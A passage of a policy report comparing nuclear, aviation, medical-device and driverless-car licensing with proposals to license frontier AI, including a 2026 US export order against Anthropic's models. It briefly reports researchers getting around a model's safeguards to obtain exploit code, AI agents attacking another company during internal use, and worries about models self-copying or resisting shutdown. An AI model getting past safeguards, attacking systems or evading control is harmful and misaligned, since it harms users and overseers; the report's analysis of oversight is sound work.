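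Another rule sets strict deadlines for contested hearings and applies to proceedings that the NRC announces from 3 December, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. A third rule would limit the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards mostly to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* reports that this rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The House has also passed a bill that would end the mandatory hearing when nobody affected asks for one (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*).

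Each change is defensible by itself, because a hearing nobody wants has little value and a committee of experts should spend its time on difficult questions. But together the changes reduce the number of independent reviews of a design while the agency is losing experienced reviewers. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks".

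TerraPower's permit suggests that an agency can review applications faster without rewriting its rules. The NRC reviewed the application under the old Part 50 rules and credited the speed to frequent meetings with the company before and after it applied. The executive order may have added pressure during the last months of the review. None of the newly permitted reactors is running yet, so it will take years to learn whether faster reviews missed anything.

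### Three certificates for an aircraft

The FAA separately approves an aircraft's design, its manufacture and each finished aircraft. A type certificate covers the design. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree which safety standards apply, and the manufacturer then shows through analysis, laboratory tests and flight tests that the design meets them. Certifying a new type usually takes five to nine years.

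A production certificate shows that the factory can build the approved design repeatedly. The FAA examines the manufacturer's quality system before granting the certificate and continues to inspect it afterward. Each aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Airlines, pilots and mechanics need their own certificates before an aircraft can carry passengers.

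The FAA can also restrict aircraft already in service. It can issue an airworthiness directive that requires airlines to inspect or repair a type of aircraft, and in an emergency it can forbid flights until they have done so. In January 2013, after batteries overheated on two Boeing 787s, the FAA grounded every 787 in the United States, even though none had crashed.

### How the allowed failure rates work

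Engineers classify each possible failure by the worst effect it could reasonably have, and a more severe effect must be less likely. The FAA's guidance on section 25.1309 of its regulations, which covers the systems of large aircraft, uses these approximate limits:

| Severity | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or discomfort and possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
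| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure came from accident records. Regulators found that large aircraft had about one serious accident in a million flight hours, and that failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. They decided that new designs should do no worse than that. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 different failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally:

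10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

A single failure must not be catastrophic, however low its calculated probability. This rule guards against errors in that calculation, because an engineer can be badly wrong about how often a part will break.

Testing can't confirm a rate this low, so engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often combinations of failures would bring the aircraft down. They don't assign failure rates to software. Software developers instead follow a standard called DO-178C, which requires more verification the worse a failure could be. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard's requirements for documentation and traceability throughout the software's life, which allow regulators to audit the work. At the strictest levels, engineers trace each part of the code back to a written requirement.

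### Checks by the manufacturer's own staff

The FAA has long authorised private individuals to make some of its findings, and since 2005 it has let companies run units for this purpose. Members of these units work for the manufacturer, but they check designs and sign approvals on the FAA's behalf. The agency decides which tasks to delegate and can take them back.

The FAA delegates some certification work to manufacturers' employees because few people know a new flight-control system as well as the engineers who made it, and the agency would struggle to hire enough of them. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. But delegation divides the employees' loyalties between the manufacturer and the FAA, and the agency may lose the skill to judge whether they have done the work well.

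### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it applied to amend that certificate instead of seeking a new one. A changed aircraft must generally meet current standards, but a manufacturer can use older ones for parts the change doesn't affect or where meeting current standards would be impractical. The MAX kept an older system for alerting pilots to faults. Boeing estimated that bringing it up to the current standard would have cost more than $10 billion.

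The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward on the wings, which affected its handling when the nose was high. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot action. The first version worked only at high speed, required signals from two kinds of sensor, and moved the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The new version relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

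Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise it and respond within a few seconds. That classification allowed a single sensor, whereas "catastrophic" would have required at least two under the rule against single failures. A US House committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken over ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic, and that Boeing hadn't told the FAA.

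Boeing also had a commercial reason to present the MAX as a small change. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. The FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, but the FAA staff responsible for training didn't know how powerful the software had become.

On 29 October 2018, a false reading from one sensor made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX until it crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond. That December it estimated that, without a repair, the fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day,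 and the FAA followed on 13 March.

By then the MAX had made roughly half a million flights. Even if each had lasted three hours, two crashes in 1.5 million hours would be over a thousand times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. The classification was based on a wrong assumption about pilots, though the arithmetic may have been correct.

In the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA's delegation of work to Boeing and its incremental approval process made each other's weaknesses worse. Because the MAX was approved as a modified 737, the FAA's review focused on what had changed, and Boeing described MCAS, an automated flight-control function, as a minor extension of an existing one. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. An international panel of aviation regulators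 concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's work was adequate. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA reported perceiving potential undue pressure.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and punishes those that knowingly hide it. The FAA must approve the individual members of a manufacturer's unit and give them advisers inside the FAA. The agency can't delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has reviewed the assumptions about how people will react. The law also prohibits managers from interfering with unit members and ordered a review of the rule on changed aircraft.

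These measures address the mistakes in the design review fairly directly, but they leave delegation in place because the FAA still can't do all the work itself. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX 9 in flight after workers at Boeing's factory had failed to reinstall four bolts. This fault was in assembly rather than design, and the FAA grounded aircraft and limited Boeing's production. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, in alternate weeks.

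### What both regimes rest on

Nuclear and aviation regulators can make useful decisions because they have several things that AI regulators mostly lack.

| Precondition | Reactors and aircraft | Frontier AI today |
|---|---|---|
| A defined product | Yes, a fixed design that changes under set rules | Partly. Developers can identify the weights exactly, but the system around them changes often |
| Accident data or physical models | Yes, both | No. Records are sparse, and no theory reliably predicts behaviour outside tests |
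| Mature standards | Yes, with detailed limits | No. Frameworks exist, but with few agreed limits |
| A skilled regulator | Yes, with thousands of staff and legal powers | Partly. Small expert institutes test models but can't refuse a release |
| Continuing supervision | Yes, through inspectors, compulsory reports and shutdown or grounding orders | Very little. Most of it is voluntary |

The lack of a physical model is probably the hardest gap to close. Engineers who know a wing's strength can calculate how it will behave in a storm unlike any encountered in test flights. Nobody can yet calculate from an AI model's weights whether it will obey a new instruction, so testers can only sample its behaviour.

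Governments could supply the other preconditions more easily. They can hire people, require incident reports and give an agency legal powers, although this would take years and they would have to compete with developers' salaries. Standards would take longer, because an authority can't set a sensible limit on something before it knows how to measure it.

Neither aircraft nor nuclear licensing began with all five. The United States issued its first aircraft type certificate in 1927, decades before anyone derived the one-in-a-billion rule, and it was licensing civilian reactors in the 1950s with almost no record of accidents. Much of the data came from the licensed companies, because regulators required them to report failures. A government that waited for complete data before licensing AI could therefore wait indefinitely. But early regulators could rely on known physics and generous safety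 margins. Their mistakes also usually affected one aircraft or one plant, whereas the developer of a popular AI model can deliver the same fault to millions of users in a day.

### The argument over the comparison

Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries they examine. They argue that because both could cause more harm than any company could pay for, rules on who is responsible must be set before the first disaster. They also want AI companies to remain responsible when others use their systems to cause damage, as nuclear operators do when poor security lets an attacker in.

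They also warn that licensing can fail, citing research which found that Japan's regulators and operators followed formal procedures before the 2011 Fukushima disaster while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". A plant could comply on paper while a serious danger went unexamined. This is an argument for letting inspectors ask their own questions and against basing a licence mainly on completed forms.

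Critics object to comparing AI with nuclear technology because nuclear weapons involve central control, clear physical limits and distinct catastrophic events, none of which applies to AI. Kierans and colleagues, who report this objection, reply that they are comparing AI with power stations, not weapons. This answers only part of the objection, since a power station also stays in one place and obeys physical laws that engineers understand. Kierans and colleagues also concede that the sources and likelihood of catastrophe from AI can seem unclear by comparison. A regulator can justify an expensive reactor safeguard by calculating how much it reduces the chance of a meltdown, but no regulator can do the same calculation for an AI model escaping human control.

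The aviation comparison is better tested for methods of finding hazards. According to research cited by Kierans and colleagues, some of the industry's methods also reveal problems in machine-learning systems, but they need continuous monitoring after deployment to remain workable. Kierans and colleagues also argue that strict documentation helped aviation innovate by reducing uncertainty about who would be liable. This is plausible but hard to check, because no comparable airliner industry has grown up without such rules.

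DO-178C itself would fit a frontier model badly. Nobody writes the model's weights line by line, so engineers can't trace each one to a requirement. Aviation regulators already face this problem. The European agency's plan for AI in aircraft calls for systems that people can understand and override. Kierans and colleagues doubt that current liability measures in Europe or the United States could deal with a catastrophic AI failure.

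Kierans and colleagues expect compulsory certification of AI to face political obstacles, so they suggest voluntary certification by a federal body. Certified developers would receive limited liability. The idea comes from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the US nuclear industry must pay after an accident. The cap would attract developers, but Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that it limits only the compensation, not the damage. If the tests were weak, certification could therefore leave victims worse off than no certification.

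Nuclear and aviation regulators are also stricter about what happens before a product reaches customers. A company can't start a commercial reactor for its own use while it waits for an operating licence. A manufacturer needs an experimental certificate to fly a prototype, and the FAA restricts where it may fly and who may be on board. AI companies often use their most advanced models internally for long periods before release, as Kierans and colleagues point out. OpenAI's agents were in internal use when they attacked Hugging Face. A licence that applied only to public deployment would therefore miss a stage that nuclear and aviation regulators have long controlled.

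## Approvals that some AI systems already need

Some AI systems already need official permission before the public can use them. California requires permits for driverless cars, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices that use AI, and China requires providers of public chatbots to complete a filing. The European Union will require assessments of high-risk systems from December 2027. In June 2026 the US government required licences for two of Anthropic's frontier models that were already in service.

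| Case | What needs approval | Who tests | What happens when the system changes | Has an authority withdrawn approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars in California | A company's use of certain vehicles under stated conditions | The company | New areas, speeds or conditions need approval, but most software updates don't | Yes, including Cruise in 2023 |
| Medical devices in the US | A device for a stated use | The manufacturer | Significant changes need a new application, unless the FDA approved them in advance | Rarely. Manufacturers usually recall a faulty device |
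| High-risk systems in the EU | A system for a stated use | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body | A substantial modification needs a new assessment | Not yet, because the rules don't apply yet |
| Public generative AI in China | A service offered to the public | The provider, then the regulator | The provider repeats its assessment after an important update | The regulator has removed services that broke the rules |
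| Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | Any foreign person's access to the models | Nobody, under any set procedure | The order had no rule on this | The government lifted the whole requirement after 18 days |

### Driverless cars in California

A company needs one permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test self-driving cars with a safety driver on public roads, another to test them without a driver, and a third to deploy them. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. The DMV's current rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, require manufacturers to test with a safety driver before they test without one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new autonomous vehicle regulations*.

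The company, not the California DMV, tests its autonomous vehicles, certifies that they are safe enough for the next stage and submits the evidence. S&P Global's *California DMV adopts comprehensive autonomous vehicle rules for light- and heavy-duty fleets* reports that the new rules also set mileage thresholds for testing and deployment. A 2025 draft proposed 50,000 miles at each stage for ordinary cars. Covering that distance without a serious crash would show, with 95% confidence, only that such crashes happen less than once in about 17,000 miles. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A threshold of this size can exclude a company that has barely tested its cars, but meeting it doesn't show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

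A deployment permit specifies where, how fast and in what conditions a company's self-driving cars may drive. The company needs the DMV's approval to extend any of these limits, but it can usually update the driving software without approval if the cars stay within them. This saves the DMV from reviewing hundreds of updates, but a bad update could make a car dangerous on a street where it has driven safely for a year.

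California has withdrawn permits several times. In 2021 it suspended Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing after one of the Chinese company's cars hit a road divider. The best-known case is Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran a robotaxi service in San Francisco.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software wrongly concluded that something had struck the car from the side, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The manoeuvre was supposed to put the car in a safe state after a collision, so the car would have passed a test that checked only whether it pulled over.

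The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not showing officials the video of the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the video. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate later found that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with officials, but that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly and staff hadn't pointed out the dragging. Cruise later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report with the federal road safety agency.

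The permit let the DMV act without first proving in court that Cruise's cars crashed too often. But the cars kept carrying passengers for 22 days after the accident, partly because the DMV depended on Cruise for the evidence. The suspension also applied only in California, though Cruise chose to stop its driverless cars in other states two days later. General Motors closed the robotaxi business in December 2024 without resuming driverless service in California.

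Since 1 July 2026, local emergency officials have also been able to order a partial stop by sending an electronic message that tells a company to keep its cars out of an area, such as the streets around a fire. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the manufacturer must then direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area for as long as the official specifies. State law gives the company two minutes to issue that direction, which is a much more exact deadline than "promptly" in SB 1047. The two minutes do not include the time the cars take to leave.

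Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that each manufacturer must tell responders how to remove a vehicle from the road and must support their training. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond.

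These duties matter most when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo robotaxis stopped in the street at dark traffic lights. The cars sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and these arrived faster than staff could answer them. A company that responds to one call in 30 seconds on an ordinary day could still fail in an emergency like this. The stopped cars also blocked traffic, so turning off the whole fleet would have made the problem worse.

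### Medical devices that can change after approval

The FDA authorises AI as part of a medical device with a stated purpose, such as software that checks brain scans for bleeding. Its public list of AI-enabled devices had passed 1,200 by mid-2025, and about three-quarters of them were for radiology. A general chatbot doesn't need authorisation just because people ask it about their symptoms, but it normally would if its developer sold it for diagnosis.

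The manufacturer tests the device and the FDA reviews the results. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, where the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. This often requires no new clinical trial. The route has some of the weakness of Boeing's amended certificate for the 737 MAX, because small differences between successive devices can add up to one that works quite unlike the first.

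If a manufacturer changes an authorised device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply again. This rule suits machines that change every few years, but it discourages manufacturers from retraining software every month, even when retraining would make it more accurate. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans, through which it authorises a range of future changes together with the original device. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

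In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Suppose the software for brain scans was tested on images from three types of scanner. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain it for a fourth type, provided that the new version finds at least 92% of bleeds in scans it has never processed before and does no worse on scans from the original three types. The manufacturer can release a version that passes without asking the FDA again, but the plan doesn't cover a version that fails or one that also detects tumours.

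The test has to be hard to pass by luck. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, and the manufacturer tries 20 such versions, each on a new set of scans, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Reusing the same scans can be worse, because engineers may gradually fit the software to them. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or how often the manufacturer can use the same test data.

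Recalls of AI-enabled devices are more common than withdrawals of their authorisation. Manufacturers have recalled dozens of these devices, often to correct the software, and the FDA can order a recall if a company refuses. There appears to be no prominent case of the FDA cancelling an AI device's authorisation because the AI performed badly. A recall is often the better remedy because it can fix a fault without taking a useful device away from hospitals.

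Change control plans are the most useful precedent here for frontier AI because they solve part of the problem that frequent updates pose for a licence. The manufacturer has to specify each kind of change in advance, which it can do for a new scanner. But the developer of a general-purpose model may find out only after training that a new version is better at hacking, so it could not have listed that change in a plan. A plan could cover routine updates to a frontier model and require a new review whenever tests revealed an unexpected capability.

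### Self-assessment in the European Union

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) will have to complete a conformity assessment under the AI Act, sign a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements, and put the CE mark on it. Most systems that are high-risk because of their use need no outside approval. The provider does the assessment itself by checking its own quality management and technical documents. These systems include software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or scores borrowers.

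An outside assessment comes from a notified body, a testing organisation that an EU member state has designated for the purpose. There are two main cases:

- Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces at a distance, need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied official European standards or specifications. If it has, it can choose to assess the system itself. For systems that police or immigration authorities will use, a public authority takes the place of the notified body.
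- AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, generally follows that product's existing procedure. Most medical software that uses AI already needs a notified body under EU law, so its assessment will cover the AI Act's requirements too.

Only the outside assessments resemble a licence, because only they require a company to get someone else's approval before going ahead. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system will often rely on the provider's own judgement that the system can halt in a safe state, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires. Even where a notified body must do the assessment, the provider usually chooses and pays it, an arrangement that worked badly for pollution audits in Gujarat.

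A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the time of the first assessment don't count as substantial, an arrangement similar to the FDA's change control plans. Certificates from notified bodies last for four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the body can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer complies. National authorities can also order a provider to take a dangerous system off the market, even if the provider assessed the system itself.

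These rules don't apply yet, so nobody has lost approval under them. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and a year later for AI in regulated products. But the European standards were late, and in 2026 the EU moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. A company could sell a system in November 2027 and avoid an assessment for years by not making significant changes to its design.

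The EU's AI Act doesn't require permission to release a general-purpose model, even one with systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to restrict such a model after its release or order its withdrawal.

### China's filing system

China comes closest to licensing chatbots as such. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and a filing before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most general chatbots. The company applies through a provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the national office makes the final decision. The filing is closer to a licence than a registration, because officials review the documents, test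 the model with their own questions and can reject the application.

By 1 November 2025, 611 services had completed the filing, up from 302 at the end of 2024. Another 306 applications built on an already filed model had gone through a lighter procedure. China has approved far more generative AI services than any other authority in the world. These figures don't include companies that applied and failed, or gave up.

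The provider tests its own system or hires someone else to test it. A technical document that a Chinese standards committee published in 2024 sets unusually exact criteria. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a larger collection, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a set of ordinary questions. The last limit is like a limit on how often a kill switch trips by mistake. Without it, a model that refused everything would pass easily.

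Many of these questions concern politics and censorship. The first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination, commercial violations and unreliable answers. The approval system has a clear test, hundreds of completed cases and the power to refuse, but passing is only weak evidence about the dangers that worry supporters of frontier licensing, such as whether a model can help with a cyberattack or evade control.

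Under the document, providers should repeat their own assessment after an important update, but they decide which updates are important. Local officials have ordered websites to stop offering chatbots that have no filing. The regulator said in June 2025 that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign against misuse, although these included small apps and programs that broke other rules. There is no well-documented case of the regulator cancelling a leading model's filing.

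The rules exempt research and internal use that doesn't serve the Chinese public. They also apply to services rather than model weights, so refusing a filing would not by itself affect copies that people had already downloaded.

### What the US government ordered in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two models share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while a small group of partners used Mythos to defend computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department demanded a licence for foreign access to either model. As quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote, "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license".

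The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, a former White House official, said the method could make a cyber weapon work. Sacks also said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

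Anthropic says it tested several less capable models, including some from rivals, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). Anthropic had shared the report with her and had an obvious interest in the outcome, but other researchers could check its claim about weaker models. Lutnick's letter gave no technical reasons that they could check.

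### The legal basis

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company immediately and confidentially that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the order. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows such letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

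The regulation names particular countries, but the order applied to all foreign nationals, including citizens of US allies. It was also doubtful whether Anthropic was exporting anything when it answered a foreign user's question, since the user receives text and the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. The department had said in published advice from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls did not cover it.

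The government could reply that access can give away the technology indirectly through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing and compares distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

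No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Four members of Congress from both parties also asked the Commerce Department what evidence it had for the controls, whether it had judged other models by the same standard, what would persuade it to lift them and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act the following month. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through a review by several agencies and had not needed one. He said it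 rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported.

### How the controls ended

The department relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let listed organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence and allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use it again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable remained restricted and that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. Anthropic restored access the next day.

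In between, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with officials on standards for future releases. It also offered officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

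Anthropic reports that CAISI, the department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This account comes from the company CAISI assessed. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the models had to be unavailable for 18 days.

### A licence in form, a kill switch in effect

The order was formally a licence requirement, but it lacked most of what makes a licence workable. Anthropic had no published test to pass, no deadline for an answer, and no standard it could point to that similar models had met. The models came back because the department stopped requiring a licence after a private negotiation, not because Anthropic obtained one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came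 after release.

The order worked better as a kill switch. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The law firm is not neutral, since it represented Legion in its case against the order, but Rozenshtein also writes that Anthropic withdrew both models within hours. This unplanned test is some evidence that a developer can quickly end access to a model it hosts, even one it also sells through several cloud companies. It doesn't show that the developer could stop an agent that resisted, since Anthropic had to turn away customers, not track down rogue copies.

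The shutdown was also only partial. The order didn't require Anthropic to delete the weights, stop the servers or keep American employees from using the models. But Americans lost access too, because Anthropic couldn't check nationality. A developer that wants to avoid a full shutdown therefore needs a way to separate its users in advance, including by country. The list of approved organisations on 26 June was this kind of graduated response, but it came two weeks late.

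The threat of another order may affect developers more than the 18 days did. Ten days before the letter, an executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary cooperation on new models and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing". Kessler was asked in July what would happen if a developer chose not to cooperate, and he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, said he didn't mind extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

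Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that in November the bureau formally repealed a January 2025 rule that had put the weights of advanced models on the list of controlled exports. The government had never enforced that rule, and the letter to Anthropic hadn't relied on it. The repeal removed a control that developers could at least read in advance, but the department may still be able to send another letter.

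## Proposals to license frontier AI and the arguments over them

Since 2023, researchers, senators and AI companies have proposed more systematic schemes than the June order to Anthropic. The schemes differ in what needs permission, who gives it and what evidence the applicant must supply, and some of the best-known don't require permission.

### Proposals from 2023 to early 2026

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should have a new agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of any company that broke its safety standards. Altman also suggested testing models for particular dangers, such as the ability to copy themselves onto other computers, and having outside experts audit developers. He didn't propose a figure for the capability threshold.

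Anderljung and colleagues made a fuller case that July. They pointed out that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and that its capabilities can spread quickly. They treated licensing as one possible way to enforce safety standards. Contributors to the paper included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although the paper notes that contributors don't necessarily agree with all of it.

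Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the subcommittee that heard Altman. In September 2023 they published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. The body would also license AI for some high-risk uses, such as facial recognition.

A licence can apply at several stages. Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, gives an example in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024). Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need a second to train a frontier model there and a third to release it. Smith wants the earlier licences partly because a rival country could steal the model during training.

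Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes staged approval for the largest AI projects. A developer would need permission before large-scale training and again before deployment, and the regulator would monitor the model afterwards. The evidence for the first decision would be weaker because there would be no finished model to test. The regulator would have to rely on the developer's plans, its security and the behaviour of its earlier models.

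Blumenthal and Hawley have since moved away from immediate licensing. Their US Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Nobody could deploy such a system without joining the programme and handing over its code, training data and weights on request. Publishing the weights would count as deployment.

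The senators' new plan is to collect evidence before deciding about licences. The Energy Department would give each developer a report on the risks it found, but the bill sets no pass mark and doesn't let the department refuse a release because of a bad result. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend permanent rules to Congress, including licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

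A company that deployed a system without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, a full year of minimum fines would come to less than 4% of that revenue, though the bill sets no maximum. In September 2026 the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The Senate doesn't appear to have voted by early December, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January.

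A proposed California ballot initiative would have gone further. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), the state's official fiscal analysis, describes a commission of seven appointed members that would review each large developer's plans for preventing harm and issue a certificate every year, which it could revoke. Developers would also have to give notice before expanding their systems' capabilities, and the commission could delay the expansion in limited circumstances.

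Fines could have reached 20% of a company's revenue from California, and executives who knowingly and wilfully broke certain rules could have gone to prison for two to six years. The office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and the companies would generally have paid for it.

The initiative doesn't appear to have become law. In November, the governor's panel of experts recommended licensed verifiers and state emergency orders, which it probably wouldn't have done if voters had just created a commission with similar powers.

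### The plans from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI no longer asks for the licensing agency that Altman described in 2023. In May 2025 he told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June 2026 would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI, which would recommend safeguards but couldn't approve or block a release.

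The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. This duty would begin only once CAISI had enough experts and computing power. The law would specify which updates needed a new evaluation. OpenAI argues that several sources of expertise are better than a "single institutional gatekeeper".

A developer that ignored a bad evaluation would face publicity and possibly lawsuits. In an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan points out that liability would give the blueprint's other duties consequences, yet OpenAI states it only as a principle. The blueprint also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although the duty to evaluate models depends on the term.

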